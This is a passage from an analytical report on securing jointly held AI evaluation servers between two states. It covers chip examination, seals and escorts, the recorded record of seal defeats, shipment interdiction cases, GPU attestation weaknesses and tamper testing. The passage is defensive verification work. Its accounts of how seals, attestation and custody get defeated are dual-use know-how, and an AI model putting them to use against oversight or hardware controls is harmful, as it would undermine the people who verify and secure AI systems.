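The second and third steps go further than the Bochum experiments, which checked only standard cells. The fourth step is needed because a hostile designer could put the backdoor in the files it discloses. Baker and colleagues consider the hardware checks technically ambitious and list matching a scanned chip to its design as an unsolved problem. An alternative is to rerun the designer's software and see whether it produces the same layout, but that software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design and may not give the same result twice.

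To shorten the work, they suggest stripping many copies of a chip at once, each down to a different layer. They also suggest scanning several chips together and using more electron beams on each layer. They say a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Working on all 100 at once would take 100 accelerators, but eight servers contain only 64. The resulting picture would also combine layers from different chips, so if the cheat had altered only one chip, the examiners would see the alteration only if that chip happened to supply the altered layer.

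They could also scan only the most important parts, such as the security module that stores a chip's keys. That makes sense for the schemes Baker and colleagues consider, in which chips report on their own activity and inspectors need to trust the reports. It would help less with a jointly guarded server, because a leak or a falsified answer could come from circuits elsewhere on the chip.

### The feasibility of audits that include destructive testing

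In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the third level, auditors have full access to the company for several years but still cannot detect compromised hardware supply chains. The fourth level is meant to withstand deliberate deception by a well-resourced opponent. It adds destructive tests on hardware samples and requires several independent audit teams. Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking US–China cooperation on AI safety may eventually require this level.

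In January 2026 they judged it infeasible for the time being. They thought it might be ready by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called the date uncertain. Their judgement covers a whole company, including its data centres, training runs and staff, so it does not rule out two states examining 16 servers. Examining a small, fixed set of machines avoids many of the obstacles, such as finding hidden computers, but checking an advanced chip is still difficult.

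Brundage and colleagues also estimated, "with very high uncertainty", that audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. At $300,000 each, eight examination units would cost one state $2.4 million to buy. Examining the boards, parts and firmware would probably add much less than that, but a serious attempt to image an accelerator could cost far more.

### What a clean result supports

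If one state's examiners finish all eight of their units and find nothing, the result applies directly only to those eight. It also applies indirectly to the operating units if the draw was random and custody has held.

Even if examiners find every alteration in the eight servers they open, a clean result shows only that fewer than 12 of the 40 servers were altered, by the usual 95 per cent standard. The chance of opening eight sound servers is about 4 per cent if 12 were altered and nearly 6 per cent if 11 were. Much of the protection comes instead from the deterrent effect of the draw, which weakens if examiners miss some of the alterations in the servers they open.

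A state's confidence after a thorough examination also depends on which part of the server it examined. It can have high confidence that the sampled boards carried no extra components and that their readable firmware was the agreed version, and reasonable confidence that the smaller chips were genuine. It can conclude little more about the accelerators than that they came from the expected maker and looked like others of their kind.

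An evaluator might accept this, but a model owner has more reason to hesitate because it cannot undo a leak. Before loading its weights, the owner would want the guarded site to be secure even if a server is trying to send data out, with no outside network connection and no way for either side to remove storage unobserved.

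## Sealing and escorting the shipment

While the two laboratories take apart their 16 examination units, the other 24 servers (eight operating units and 16 spares) are stored under both parties' seals. Storage could last months if either state tries to image chips, and the servers also have to travel to the guarded site, perhaps across the Pacific. Seals help the parties detect whether anyone accessed a server while it was unobserved, and escorts shorten those periods.

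### Tags and seals

A tag identifies an item, as a number plate identifies a car. A seal shows whether somebody has opened the item, like the plastic ring that snaps when somebody first unscrews a water bottle. *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston and Garcia, Los Alamos, 2002) describes seals as devices meant to detect unauthorised access, entry or tampering. Unlike a lock, a seal doesn't have to keep anybody out, so a loop of thin wire makes a good seal if an intruder cannot cut it and put it back together unnoticed.

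A server in transit needs both a tag to identify it and a seal to show whether it has been opened. If it has only a tag, a cheat can open the server, alter it and close it again. If it has only a seal, a cheat can cut the seal off and fit another of the same kind. Seals therefore generally need tags of their own, as Anderson and colleagues note. Serial numbers make poor tags because anybody with a label printer can copy them. Anderson and colleagues report that a skilled counterfeiter could probably copy any tag on the market, so Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment was working on tags made from random patterns.

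Some of the server's own features can serve as tags. Attestation signatures taken at the warehouse and the site can show that an accelerator is the same chip, but only while the server is running and only for parts with their own keys. Circuit boards have no keys, but no two have quite the same solder joints or scratches. The parties can photograph the boards for later comparison when they open the cases at the warehouse to read the firmware.

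### How the main types work

To make a reflective particle tag, a technician spreads clear resin full of tiny reflective flakes on a surface and lets it harden. The flakes lie at random angles, so each one glints only when light reaches it from a particular direction. A reader photographs the patch under light from several directions in turn. A photograph of the patch, stuck on a substitute server, would look much the same under every light, and a physical copy would need hundreds of flakes in the right places at the right angles. A patch laid across the joint between a server's lid and its case also works as a seal, because lifting the lid cracks the resin.

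A fibre-optic seal is a loop of optical fibre that passes through a handle or hasp, with both ends held in a small plastic body. One type uses a bundle of many thin fibres. When the technician closes the body, a blade cuts some of the fibres at random, so light sent into one end comes out of the other as a pattern of bright dots. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with later photographs. To restore the pattern after cutting the loop, someone would have to rejoin the two halves of every fibre.

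An electronic loop seal sends pulses of light round the loop and records the time of every interruption. Inspectors can compare those times with the escorts' log, which they can't do with a passive seal. However, the electronic seal needs a battery and a circuit, and both parties must confirm that the circuit does nothing else.

A tamper-indicating enclosure protects the whole surface of a case, including the sides, where a seal on the lid would not reveal a drilled hole. Anderson and colleagues describe the British approach, which was to embed a network of optical fibres in a plastic or fabric cover. Breaking through the cover would probably change the light coming out of the network, even if somebody repaired the hole. In 2012 the British team thought this promising but was not sure it had found the best way to use the fibres. According to NNSA, both countries used versions of their own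 enclosures to protect monitoring equipment in the 2011 exercise. Afterwards the participants agreed that enclosures needed more work.

The newest type of enclosure derives a secret key from its own electrical properties. Engineers wrap a circuit in foil that contains a fine mesh of conductors, and small variations in manufacture make every mesh slightly different. When the device starts, it measures the capacitances between the conductors and calculates the key from them. Drilling or peeling the foil changes the capacitances, so the device calculates the wrong key and cannot unlock its data. The device does not store the key, so an intruder has nothing to repair or steal while the power is off.

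Researchers in Germany have built foils like this for small modules, but not for a server, which needs a constant flow of cooling air. In 2022 a group in Bochum placed antennas inside the case of a whole server, measured how radio waves travelled between them, and found that even a thin needle pushed into the case changed the signal. Both methods are still at the research stage, and neither has a record of use between states.

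### Where the seals go

A server has more openings than its lid, and each one gives an intruder a different opportunity.

| Place | What somebody could do there | Suitable seal |
|---|---|---|
| Lid and joints of the case | Change cards, memory or firmware chips | Reflective particle tags across the joints |
| Network and USB ports, drive bays | Attach a device or swap a drive | Tagged covers, or resin if the port will never be used |
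| Power inlets | Start the management controller and rewrite its firmware | Tagged covers |
| Air grilles at front and back | Reach inside with thin tools | An enclosure round the whole server |
| Crate | Reach the server | Fibre loop round the crate |
| Shipping container | Reach all the crates | Electronic fibre seal that records times |

The power inlets are easy to overlook. The management controller runs even when the server is switched off, so an intruder may need only a power cable and a network cable to reach it.

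If each party sealed every opening separately, using five seals per server, 24 servers would carry 240 seals. At five minutes to check and photograph each seal, a team would need 20 hours per round. A server that is switched off needs no cooling, so for the journey the parties could put each one in a fibre-optic enclosure and close it with one seal from each party. This would reduce the count to 48 seals and each round to four hours. The tags and seals from the day of the draw would stay on underneath for the check on arrival.

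Layered sealing also helps during legitimate inspections. A customs officer who opens a crate breaks its seals but leaves the enclosure around the server intact.

### Two sets of seals and two sets of photographs

Each party should attach its own seals, because it can't rely on seals made by the other party, which may have kept duplicates and will know their weaknesses best. A seal could also hide something, such as a tracking device, so each party can bring many more seals than it needs and let the other pick some at random to take apart. The parties should also allow only passive seals on the servers and keep electronic ones on the container.

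Both parties should photograph both sets of seals. If the model owner has the only photographs of its own seals, it could try to get out of an evaluation by breaking one during the journey and claiming that the damage happened in a warehouse the other side controlled. Photographs by both parties at every check would show between which two stops the damage occurred, though not who did it. After each round, the two teams can hash all the photographs and sign one list of the hashes, so that neither can later replace a photograph undetected.

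In the 2011 exercise, a British host took the first photograph of a seal while an American inspector watched. Unused servers contain no secrets, so each party can photograph their seals with its own camera.

A pattern of reflective flakes looks different from another angle or under another lamp, so a genuine seal may look like a forgery if the photographs are taken differently. A rigid frame that holds the camera and lamp at a fixed distance from the seal would help, much as alignment tools helped the monitors at Burghfield in 2008. Anderson and colleagues report that people comparing the patterns by eye did better than a computer, partly because the software handled changes in lighting poorly. Image software has improved greatly since then, so the parties should repeat that test before they choose a method.

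### The record of seal defeats

The best evidence on how well seals work comes from a Los Alamos team led by Roger Johnston, and it is discouraging. The team's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, an early study by Johnston and Garcia, covered 94 different seals. According to a 1997 Los Alamos news release, the team took between three seconds and two hours to defeat each one, with an average of four minutes. In most cases it opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage.

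Expensive seals did hardly any better, with each extra dollar adding less than one second, on average, to the time needed to defeat them. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) later analysed a larger set more thoroughly in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. The team eventually studied 244 designs, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and 19 per cent had a role in nuclear safeguards.

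The four minutes cover only the attack itself. A cheat would also have to obtain the same seals and practise, but a state can easily do both, and Cankaya's attacker, who rehearses on replicas, would arrive well prepared. Johnston's team consisted of specialists, as a state's team would. The results do not cover every modern seal, but they are a good reason to assume that a capable opponent can defeat any single seal if left alone with the crate for an hour or two.

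The team explains that defeating seals is "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". A forged seal only has to look right to the person who checks it, so a seal is only as good as its inspection. An inspector who just glances at a crate to see that its seal is still there will miss almost any competent attack. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) adds that no seal is best for every purpose or impossible to defeat, and that makers and users usually overestimate their seals, often greatly. *Tamper-Evident Seals* (Schneier, 2006), a summary of Johnston's work, notes that teaching inspectors what to look for is often as important as the seal.

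Before the shipment, each party can measure how often its inspectors detect tampered seals. Its specialists would open and repair some of its own seals and mix them with untouched ones, and its inspectors would try to pick out the repaired ones. If the inspectors find only half, the party can train them further or choose another seal.

Several layers improve the odds, provided that the seals are of different kinds. Suppose inspectors notice a defeated seal half the time, and a cheat has to get through seals on the crate, the enclosure and the server's lid. If the inspectors' misses are independent, the chance that all three seals pass is

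½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

If all three seals are the same kind, a cheat who has learned to repair one well can repair them all, so the chance of success may stay close to a half.

Johnston also worked on seals that depend less on visual inspection. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until somebody checks it, which gives the intruder time to remove the evidence. Schneier describes electronic seals that use "anti-evidence". The seal holds a passcode from the start and erases it if anybody interferes, so an intruder would have to restore a passcode that no longer exists. For moving cargo, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco present early results from a crude prototype called "Town Crier" in *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection*. The name refers to the watchman who called out at intervals that all was well, so that people took alarm when they heard nothing.

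### Equipment that travelled unescorted

Cargo that travels without an escort is protected mainly by its seals, and intelligence agencies have exploited unescorted shipments. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal report from the US National Security Agency (NSA), dated June 2010, in which a manager described how the agency intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on the way to its targets. Staff took the packages to a secret location, installed implants that would later contact the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs showed them carefully opening a Cisco carton. One implant made contact several months after delivery and gave the agency access to a foreign network.

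Cisco said it had not known about the interceptions, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later offered to ship some customers' orders to addresses with no visible connection to them. This version of the blind buy would help little when a government already knows from the export licence who the customer is. The case is especially relevant to an evaluation because the vendor's state apparently did not need the vendor's help, so an honest server company with clean warehouses would not have protected the customer.

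In 1984 American technicians found Soviet bugs in 16 IBM electric typewriters from the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs detected what people typed and transmitted it by radio. The Americans thought the bugs had probably been installed while Soviet customs held typewriters before delivery. The machines looked normal from the outside, and the technicians found the first bug by X-ray.

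### The escorts and their log

Escorts from both parties should stay with the servers from the warehouse door to the guarded site. If each party has two people on duty, one can follow an official who takes a crate away while the other stays with the rest. With three shifts a day, each party needs six escorts. The 24 servers weigh a few tonnes with their crates and fit in a single truck or aircraft. Splitting the shipment in two would double the number of escorts.

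Nobody has published a procedure for such a journey. It might look like this:

| Leg | With the cargo | What both parties log |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Escorts from both parties, warehouse staff | Tag and seal checks, weight of each crate, container number |
| Road | One escort from each party in the truck, the others in a car behind | Route, every stop, container seal at each stop |
| Customs | All escorts on duty, named customs officers | Who opened what, why, and which new seals went on |
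| Air freight | Escorts on the ground until the hold closes and on board for the flight | Pallet number, times at which the hold opened and closed |
| Overnight storage | Two guards from each party | Everybody who entered, lock and seal checks at each shift change |
| Unloading | Escorts and both parties' site guards | Tag and seal checks, signatures for every crate |

At each change of shift, the outgoing and incoming escorts should walk round the cargo together and check every outer seal. They all then sign one handover sheet listing the time and place, the number of crates, the state of the seals and anything unusual since the last change. Each party keeps a copy. The PG monitors in 2008 learned how important handover briefings are, even though they were working with allies in one building.

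Each party can also put its own position recorder in the container. Someone with the right transmitter can fake satellite navigation signals, so the recorders can support an escort's account but cannot replace the escort.

### From the warehouse to the airport

At loading, the escorts compare every tag with the list that both parties signed on the day of the draw. They also weigh the crates, which will catch a crude substitute but not an implant that weighs a few grams. From then on, they check the container seal first at every stop.

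Carriers are a weak point because they have legitimate reasons to handle the cargo. Drivers stop, depots move containers between trucks, and freight companies repack damaged crates. A carrier's staff may also change at short notice without raising suspicion. The carrier is subject to the laws of the country it operates in, so a government can pressure it as it can the vendor. The contract should name a single vehicle with no intermediate depot, and the escorts should have the right to refuse a change of truck or driver.

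### Customs

Customs officers are a harder problem because they have legal authority to order a container opened, take a crate to another room and make the escorts wait outside. They also work for a government, which in an evaluation between two states is likely to be one of the parties. Officers of the vendor's state see the servers on export, and officers of the host state see them on import. Even honest officers routinely break seals and fit their own, which makes a dishonest officer harder to spot.

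Arms control offers a precedent. The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, let the host examine the inspectors' equipment at the point of entry, but only in the inspectors' presence. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a store that took two keys to open, so neither side could reach it alone.

The two states could write similar rules into the evaluation agreement. Customs officers could X-ray a crate or open it while escorts from both parties watched, but they could not open the enclosure around a server. If an officer insisted on opening an enclosure, that server would be removed from the shipment and never go into service. The agreement would also have to bind the customs service under domestic law, and officers on every shift would have to know about it. Each customs service could name the officers who would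 handle the shipment, and the escorts could meet them beforehand.

### Air freight

Air cargo must also be screened for explosives, which may mean opening crates. American rules let approved facilities screen cargo before it reaches the airport, as long as it stays secure on the way. The parties could have the crates screened at the warehouse in front of both teams, just before fitting the crate seals.

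At the airport, handlers load crates onto pallets in a cargo shed, often many hours before departure and out of the customer's sight. Museums that lend valuable paintings send a courier to watch the handlers load the pallet and wait until the aircraft leaves. The same courier or a colleague meets the aircraft when it lands. Server escorts could do the same if the airport issued them passes in time.

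The flight is probably the safest leg, since few people are on board and none can bring laboratory equipment. The risk is an unplanned landing, which is less likely with a direct flight on a chartered freighter. Freighters often have a few seats for escorts. If the aircraft diverts, the escorts should be at the hold before anybody opens it.

### Storage and unloading

For overnight storage, the escorts need a room with one door. Both parties search it before the crates go in, each puts its own lock on the door, and guards from both stay outside. Inspectors in Norway used a secured store in much the same way in 2009.

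The servers are harder to protect during the long wait for the examiners' results than on any single night, because an opponent with months to work on a warehouse can prepare much better than one with an hour in a cargo shed. Guarding the warehouse day and night for that long would be expensive. The parties could instead ship the 24 servers soon after the draw and keep them sealed and switched off at the site that both already guard. If the laboratories then found an alteration, the parties would have wasted the freight costs but would not have exposed any weights or test questions.

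At unloading, escorts who have watched the cargo for days hand it over to site guards who have never seen it. The escorts should stay until the guards have checked every crate's tag against the list and signed for the crate. The escorts should also hand over the full log, since the site team will need to know about any irregularity when it examines the seals closely.

### When an escort loses sight of the cargo

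Sooner or later an escort will miss a flight, fall ill or find a door locked. The parties need a rule for this before the journey starts, because each will suspect the other of having caused the gap. The rule could work as follows:

1. The escort who has lost sight of the cargo tells the senior escort on each side at once, and both write down the time.
2. The cargo stops at the next safe place, and nobody touches it until both parties are there.
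3. Both teams check the container seal, photograph it and compare it with earlier pictures.
4. If the seal matches and the gap was shorter than an agreed limit, the journey continues. The log marks the servers for a closer check on arrival.
5. If the seal does not match or the gap was longer, both teams check every crate and enclosure. Any server they cannot clear stays out of service.

The limit should depend on how long an attack takes. Four minutes may be enough to defeat one seal, but to alter a server, an intruder has to get through the container, the crate and the enclosure, open the server, make the change and then restore everything. Each party could have its own specialists try this on a practice crate, and the parties could set the limit at a fraction of the faster team's time.

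If the parties ship everything together, one long gap in custody could cast doubt on all 24 servers, including the spares. Replacing them at $300,000 each would cost $7.2 million. If the parties sent the spares on a later flight with separate escorts and the first shipment failed, they would still have 16 servers, enough to examine eight and run the evaluation on the other eight.

A party that expected a bad result might also arrange a gap in the chain of custody to stop the evaluation. To remove this temptation, the agreement should require a replacement shipment after a failed one, paid for by whichever party had the cargo to itself.

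### Dummy servers in the Supermicro case

Escorts can also be fooled. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, the server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Supermicro's auditors.

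According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, while one of the defendants supplied photographs and videos of the dummy servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that another defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer to control access during audits.

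The same dummies allegedly appeared again in December 2025, when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers on the dummies and their boxes. The men then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that Ting-Wei Sun, the broker among the defendants, answered questions during the inspection while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

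Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove every detail of the indictment. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and the third defendant is still at large. Supermicro was not charged and says the three broke its rules.

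These checks covered stock in a warehouse, and the people accused wanted to sell servers rather than spy, but their methods would work equally well against a careless escort during a shipment. Heat softens ordinary label glue, so someone can move a sticker from a real server to a fake one in minutes. Counting boxes with the right labels therefore doesn't confirm that the real servers are inside. A hardened resin tag with a recorded pattern would be much harder to move.

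Escorts should therefore take their own photographs and accept none from the other side or the vendor. They should also pay for their own meals and hotels, and ask for proof of identity from anyone who speaks for the warehouse or the carrier. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the dummies, but escorts cannot do that without breaking the seals, so they have to rely on tags and weights until the servers reach the site.

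## Acceptance testing on arrival

At the guarded site, the two teams can break the seals and switch the servers on. Acceptance testing is the set of checks they run before the model owner loads its weights and the evaluator loads its questions. It is the last good chance to settle doubts about the hardware. No secrets should go onto any server until all eight operating units have passed every check, because the servers may share a network and one bad unit could reach the others.

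Nobody has published an acceptance plan for jointly held AI servers. A plan with 60 checks per server might look like this:

| Test, in order | What the teams compare the result with | Checks per server |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and tags | Photographs from the warehouse and the journey | 6 |
| Weight and X-ray, case closed | The same server's weight and X-rays at the warehouse | 4 |
| Parts list | The specification and the warehouse photographs of the boards | 20 |
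| Firmware read-out, power off | The reference hashes | 10 |
| Attestation | The makers' certificates and the reference hashes | 9 |
| Functional tests | Known answers, the other servers and records from the examination units | 11 |

The teams check the seals first because every later step breaks or disturbs them. They weigh and X-ray the server before opening it because the warehouse baseline was also recorded with the server closed, and because nobody can add or remove a part until the lid comes off. An X-ray will show an extra circuit board or a missing module, but the heavy heat sinks over the accelerators will hide small components.

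Next the teams open the case and compare the parts with the list, still without connecting a power cable. The management controller starts as soon as the server has mains power, and altered firmware could then replace itself with a clean copy before anyone reads it. The teams therefore read out the firmware before the first start. Attestation comes after that because it needs a running machine. The functional tests come last because altered firmware could make the server behave correctly during the tests.

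Apple already does something similar with the servers behind Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and arms a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. According to a report by Apple (2026) covering the year to April 2026, a server must pass five checks before it gets a certificate, and people from three different teams must take part in issuing it. They first confirm they are using an approved version of the testing software, and they can repeat any check by hand. Two rival states could copy most of this, but Apple's three teams all work for the company that designs the main chips in its original servers, and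 none of them gains if a good server fails the checks.

### What attestation checks

On a current Nvidia accelerator, attestation takes more steps than a single signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis that includes experiments on the H100, a chip of the same generation as the H200, describes the process:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
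2. When the chip starts, it runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code authenticates and loads the next layer of firmware.
3. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for it.
4. The verifier, a program that the person checking runs, collects five certificates leading from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root that the server's driver supplies with its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
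5. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
6. The chip sends a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
7. The verifier fetches Nvidia's signed list of expected values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch fails the chip.

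The main processor also produces a signed statement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with the accelerators' checks in a server from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's. An Intel processor signs a measurement of the software that started on it, and each accelerator releases the keys for an encrypted session only after its own certificates have been verified. The hardware then protects the weights and prompts in the processor, in the accelerators and on the links between them. A server with eight accelerators produces nine results, one for each accelerator and one for the processor.

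The guarded site will have no internet connection, but the fifth and seventh steps rely on Nvidia's online services. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers disconnected sites a local store of the data these services provide, under an agreement with the company. Each of the two states could instead bring a copy it made on the day they recorded the reference hashes. Each team should run its own verifier and send the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old report.

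### What attestation leaves open

If an accelerator passes, the teams have evidence that it is a genuine Nvidia chip running firmware that Nvidia signed, but they have learned nothing about the board it sits on. *PA-Boot* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that secure start-up on machines with several processors checks the firmware but trusts the additional processors without checking them. Somebody who intercepts a shipment could replace one of those processors or add a chip to the line that connects them. The paper presents a protocol in which the processors identify themselves to each other at start-up, and proves mathematically that it detects both attacks. In simulation, the protocol added about 5 per cent to Linux's start-up time. It is a research prototype, however, and assumes that the chipmaker and the board maker are honest.

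Zhang and colleagues also mention an attack that a firmware read-out would miss. In a demonstration prompted by the Bloomberg story about Supermicro boards, a device sat between the management controller and its firmware chip and altered the code on its way to the controller. Technicians who removed the firmware chip and read it would find exactly the agreed contents. To catch the added device, the teams have to compare the board itself with its warehouse photographs.

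The signing authority is a bigger problem for China than for the United States. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains that the company hosts the expected values, a verification service and the revocation service. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company both vouches for the identity of its network cards and supplies the values they should report. Intel runs a separate verifier for its processors. A Chinese evaluator would therefore depend on two American companies to verify American hardware. If the US government made Nvidia sign an altered version of the firmware and publish matching values, every chip running it would pass verification.

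When Apple began running some of its AI service on Google's servers in 2026, it required attestation from at least two independent vendors for any part that could leak user data, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. It also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware. Requiring two vendors protects Apple well because an attacker would have to corrupt both, but it protects China much less if both vendors answer to the same government.

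One current network card has spare slots where Nvidia lets customers store their own certificate chains, which allows a check that relies less on the vendor's authority. Each state could fill a slot at the warehouse and check it at the site to confirm that the card is the same one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) builds on research showing that small timing differences can distinguish individual chips, and uses them to identify an accelerator without any vendor key. Neither method shows that the hardware was sound when the parties chose it.

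In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from servers they had physical access to, and the processor makers Intel and AMD responded that their protections are not designed to resist such attacks. Someone left alone with a server for long enough may therefore be able to forge its signatures, so passing attestation cannot make up for a gap in custody. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protecting AI hardware against physical attack by states among the open problems.

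Genuine firmware may also have weaknesses. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes an attempt to read an H100's control registers from outside while its protected mode was on. Nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia does not publish what these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain them. A model owner would want the answer before relying on the protected mode to keep its weights from the evaluator.

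### Known answers, timing and power

Functional tests check whether the server computes correctly. The simplest are calculations, such as multiplying large matrices of whole numbers, whose exact answers each state can work out beforehand on its own computers. The teams can also run a model with public weights and compare its outputs with those from other machines, provided they control the usual variation between runs. The tests should use every accelerator, all the memory and every link between chips, because an alteration may affect only one of them.

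Kouzes and colleagues recommended choosing the reference items for functional tests at random, and testing equipment under unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. When testing a server, the two states could draw the test calculations from a long list by the same method they used to draw the servers. They could repeat some calculations with the room hot, a power supply unplugged or the clock set months ahead.

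Extra circuitry draws power and sometimes adds delay, so the teams should also compare power draw and timing across the eight servers and with the records from the examination units. The power comparison works best when the servers are nearly idle. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kilowatts under full load, and a hidden chip using a tenth of a watt would add one part in 100,000, far less than the ordinary variation between chips. If the server draws 50 watts in standby, the same chip adds one part in 500, which a good meter can measure, although fans and power supplies may still vary by more than that.

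The model owner also needs tests for leaks. Tolk listed emissions testing among the host's checks on measuring equipment, including tests for radio signals, high-frequency signals on cables, and sound. The model owner could run these tests while the server works on a dummy model that is the same size as the real one but filled with random numbers.

The teams should also open one sealed spare, chosen at random, and run the same tests on it. This is most useful if the spares travelled separately. If somebody altered all eight operating units on the journey, comparing them with one another would not reveal the change, but comparing them with the spare might. Afterwards, the parties can keep the spare as a reference machine that never holds secrets.

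### Differential fuzz testing

Fuzz testing means feeding a system random inputs to see whether it misbehaves. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to detect tampering with arms-control instruments. An inspector runs a secret random sequence of settings on an instrument known to be sound and records the outputs. After the host has had the instrument, the inspector runs the same sequence again and looks for differences. The comparison covers the hardware, firmware, software libraries and settings together, unlike a hash of one program.

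The team tried this on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small computer, using a weak caesium source. They took 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, randomly changing two detector settings and, in one experiment, the computer's clock. The detector sorts what it records into 1,024 energy channels. Because radioactive decay is random, two honest runs never match exactly, so the team needed a measure of how far apart they were. If *x* and *y* are the counts in the same channel in the two runs, the measure is the average over all 1,024 channels of

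(*x* − *y*)² / (*x* + *y*).

For instance, counts of 100 and 120 contribute 400/220, or about 1.8. If the two runs differ only by chance, the average contribution is near 1.

The researchers then took the role of the host and attacked their own system in two ways. Both attacks altered a common software library but not the measurement program, so the program's hash would not have changed.

| Attack | What it did | Alarm threshold | Sound detector | Altered detector |
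|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | Added 10 per cent to the counts between 2 and 3 pm, when the inspection was due | 2 | No alarms | 38 of 100 measurements |
| Counts-based | Added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected figure | 4 | One apparent false alarm | 70 of 100 measurements |

A host could use the first attack to hide the removal of a tenth of a warhead's radioactive material. The test caught the attack because it set the clock to random times between 1 pm and 4 pm, and about a third of those times fell in the hour when the altered code was active.

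These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The team took both sets of measurements in the same place within a few hours, because the detector drifts with temperature. Even so, they had to double the threshold for the second attack, and they acknowledge that this adjustment was somewhat ad hoc. They also designed both the attacks and the test.

The method should suit servers better in one respect, since a server's arithmetic is far more repeatable than radioactive decay. But it needs a reference machine known to be sound. Each state could come close to having one by running a secret sequence on its examination units before taking them apart. If its examiners then found nothing wrong, the state would use the recorded outputs as its baseline and run the same sequence on the operating units at the site. Vavrek and colleagues suggest running different sequences on several copies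 in parallel, which would let eight examination units cover eight times as many settings as one unit in the same time.

### Why a dormant alteration can pass

All these tests can detect only misbehaviour that occurs while they are running. Tolk warned that performance testing will not detect a hidden switch. Vavrek and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions when it recognised a laboratory test. They also admit that their own test, which used caesium alone, would miss an attack triggered only by plutonium or uranium.

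Random testing is much more likely to find an alteration with a broad trigger than one with a narrow trigger. An alteration that is active for one hour in three has almost no chance of staying hidden through 100 tests at random times. If it is triggered only by one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possibilities, and a team that tried a billion random numbers every second for a year would have less than a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it.

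An evaluator that planted an alteration could put its trigger in one of the secret evaluation questions, and a model owner could put one in the model's weights. Neither will provide the real questions or weights for acceptance testing, because that would mean loading secrets before the tests were over. The dummy model and the altered clock help detect alterations with broad triggers, such as a date or the size of the model in memory. For a narrow trigger, the teams must rely on the physical examination to find the circuit or code that responds to it.

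### When a check fails

Some honest servers will fail a check. A camera may be slightly out of place, a connector may have worked loose on the journey, or a reading may fall just outside its permitted range. Suppose each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of showing an anomaly in a sound server. Eight servers with 60 checks each make 480 checks, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one anomaly in an entirely honest shipment is

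1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent.

If the parties rejected a shipment after any anomaly, they would reject 38 per cent of honest shipments. Ignoring single anomalies would be worse, because an altered server may fail only one check. The parties could instead widen the permitted range for each check, and Vavrek and colleagues say that future versions of their test should correct for the number of comparisons. Reducing the 38 per cent to about 5 per cent would require a false-anomaly rate of about 0.01 per cent per check. But wider ranges would also let more real alterations through.

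It is better to keep the checks sensitive and agree beforehand on a response that grows with the evidence:

1. **Recheck.** Both teams repeat the failed check three times, using both sides' instruments. A random error has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of recurring in three tries. An alteration that shows up half the time has a seven-in-eight chance.
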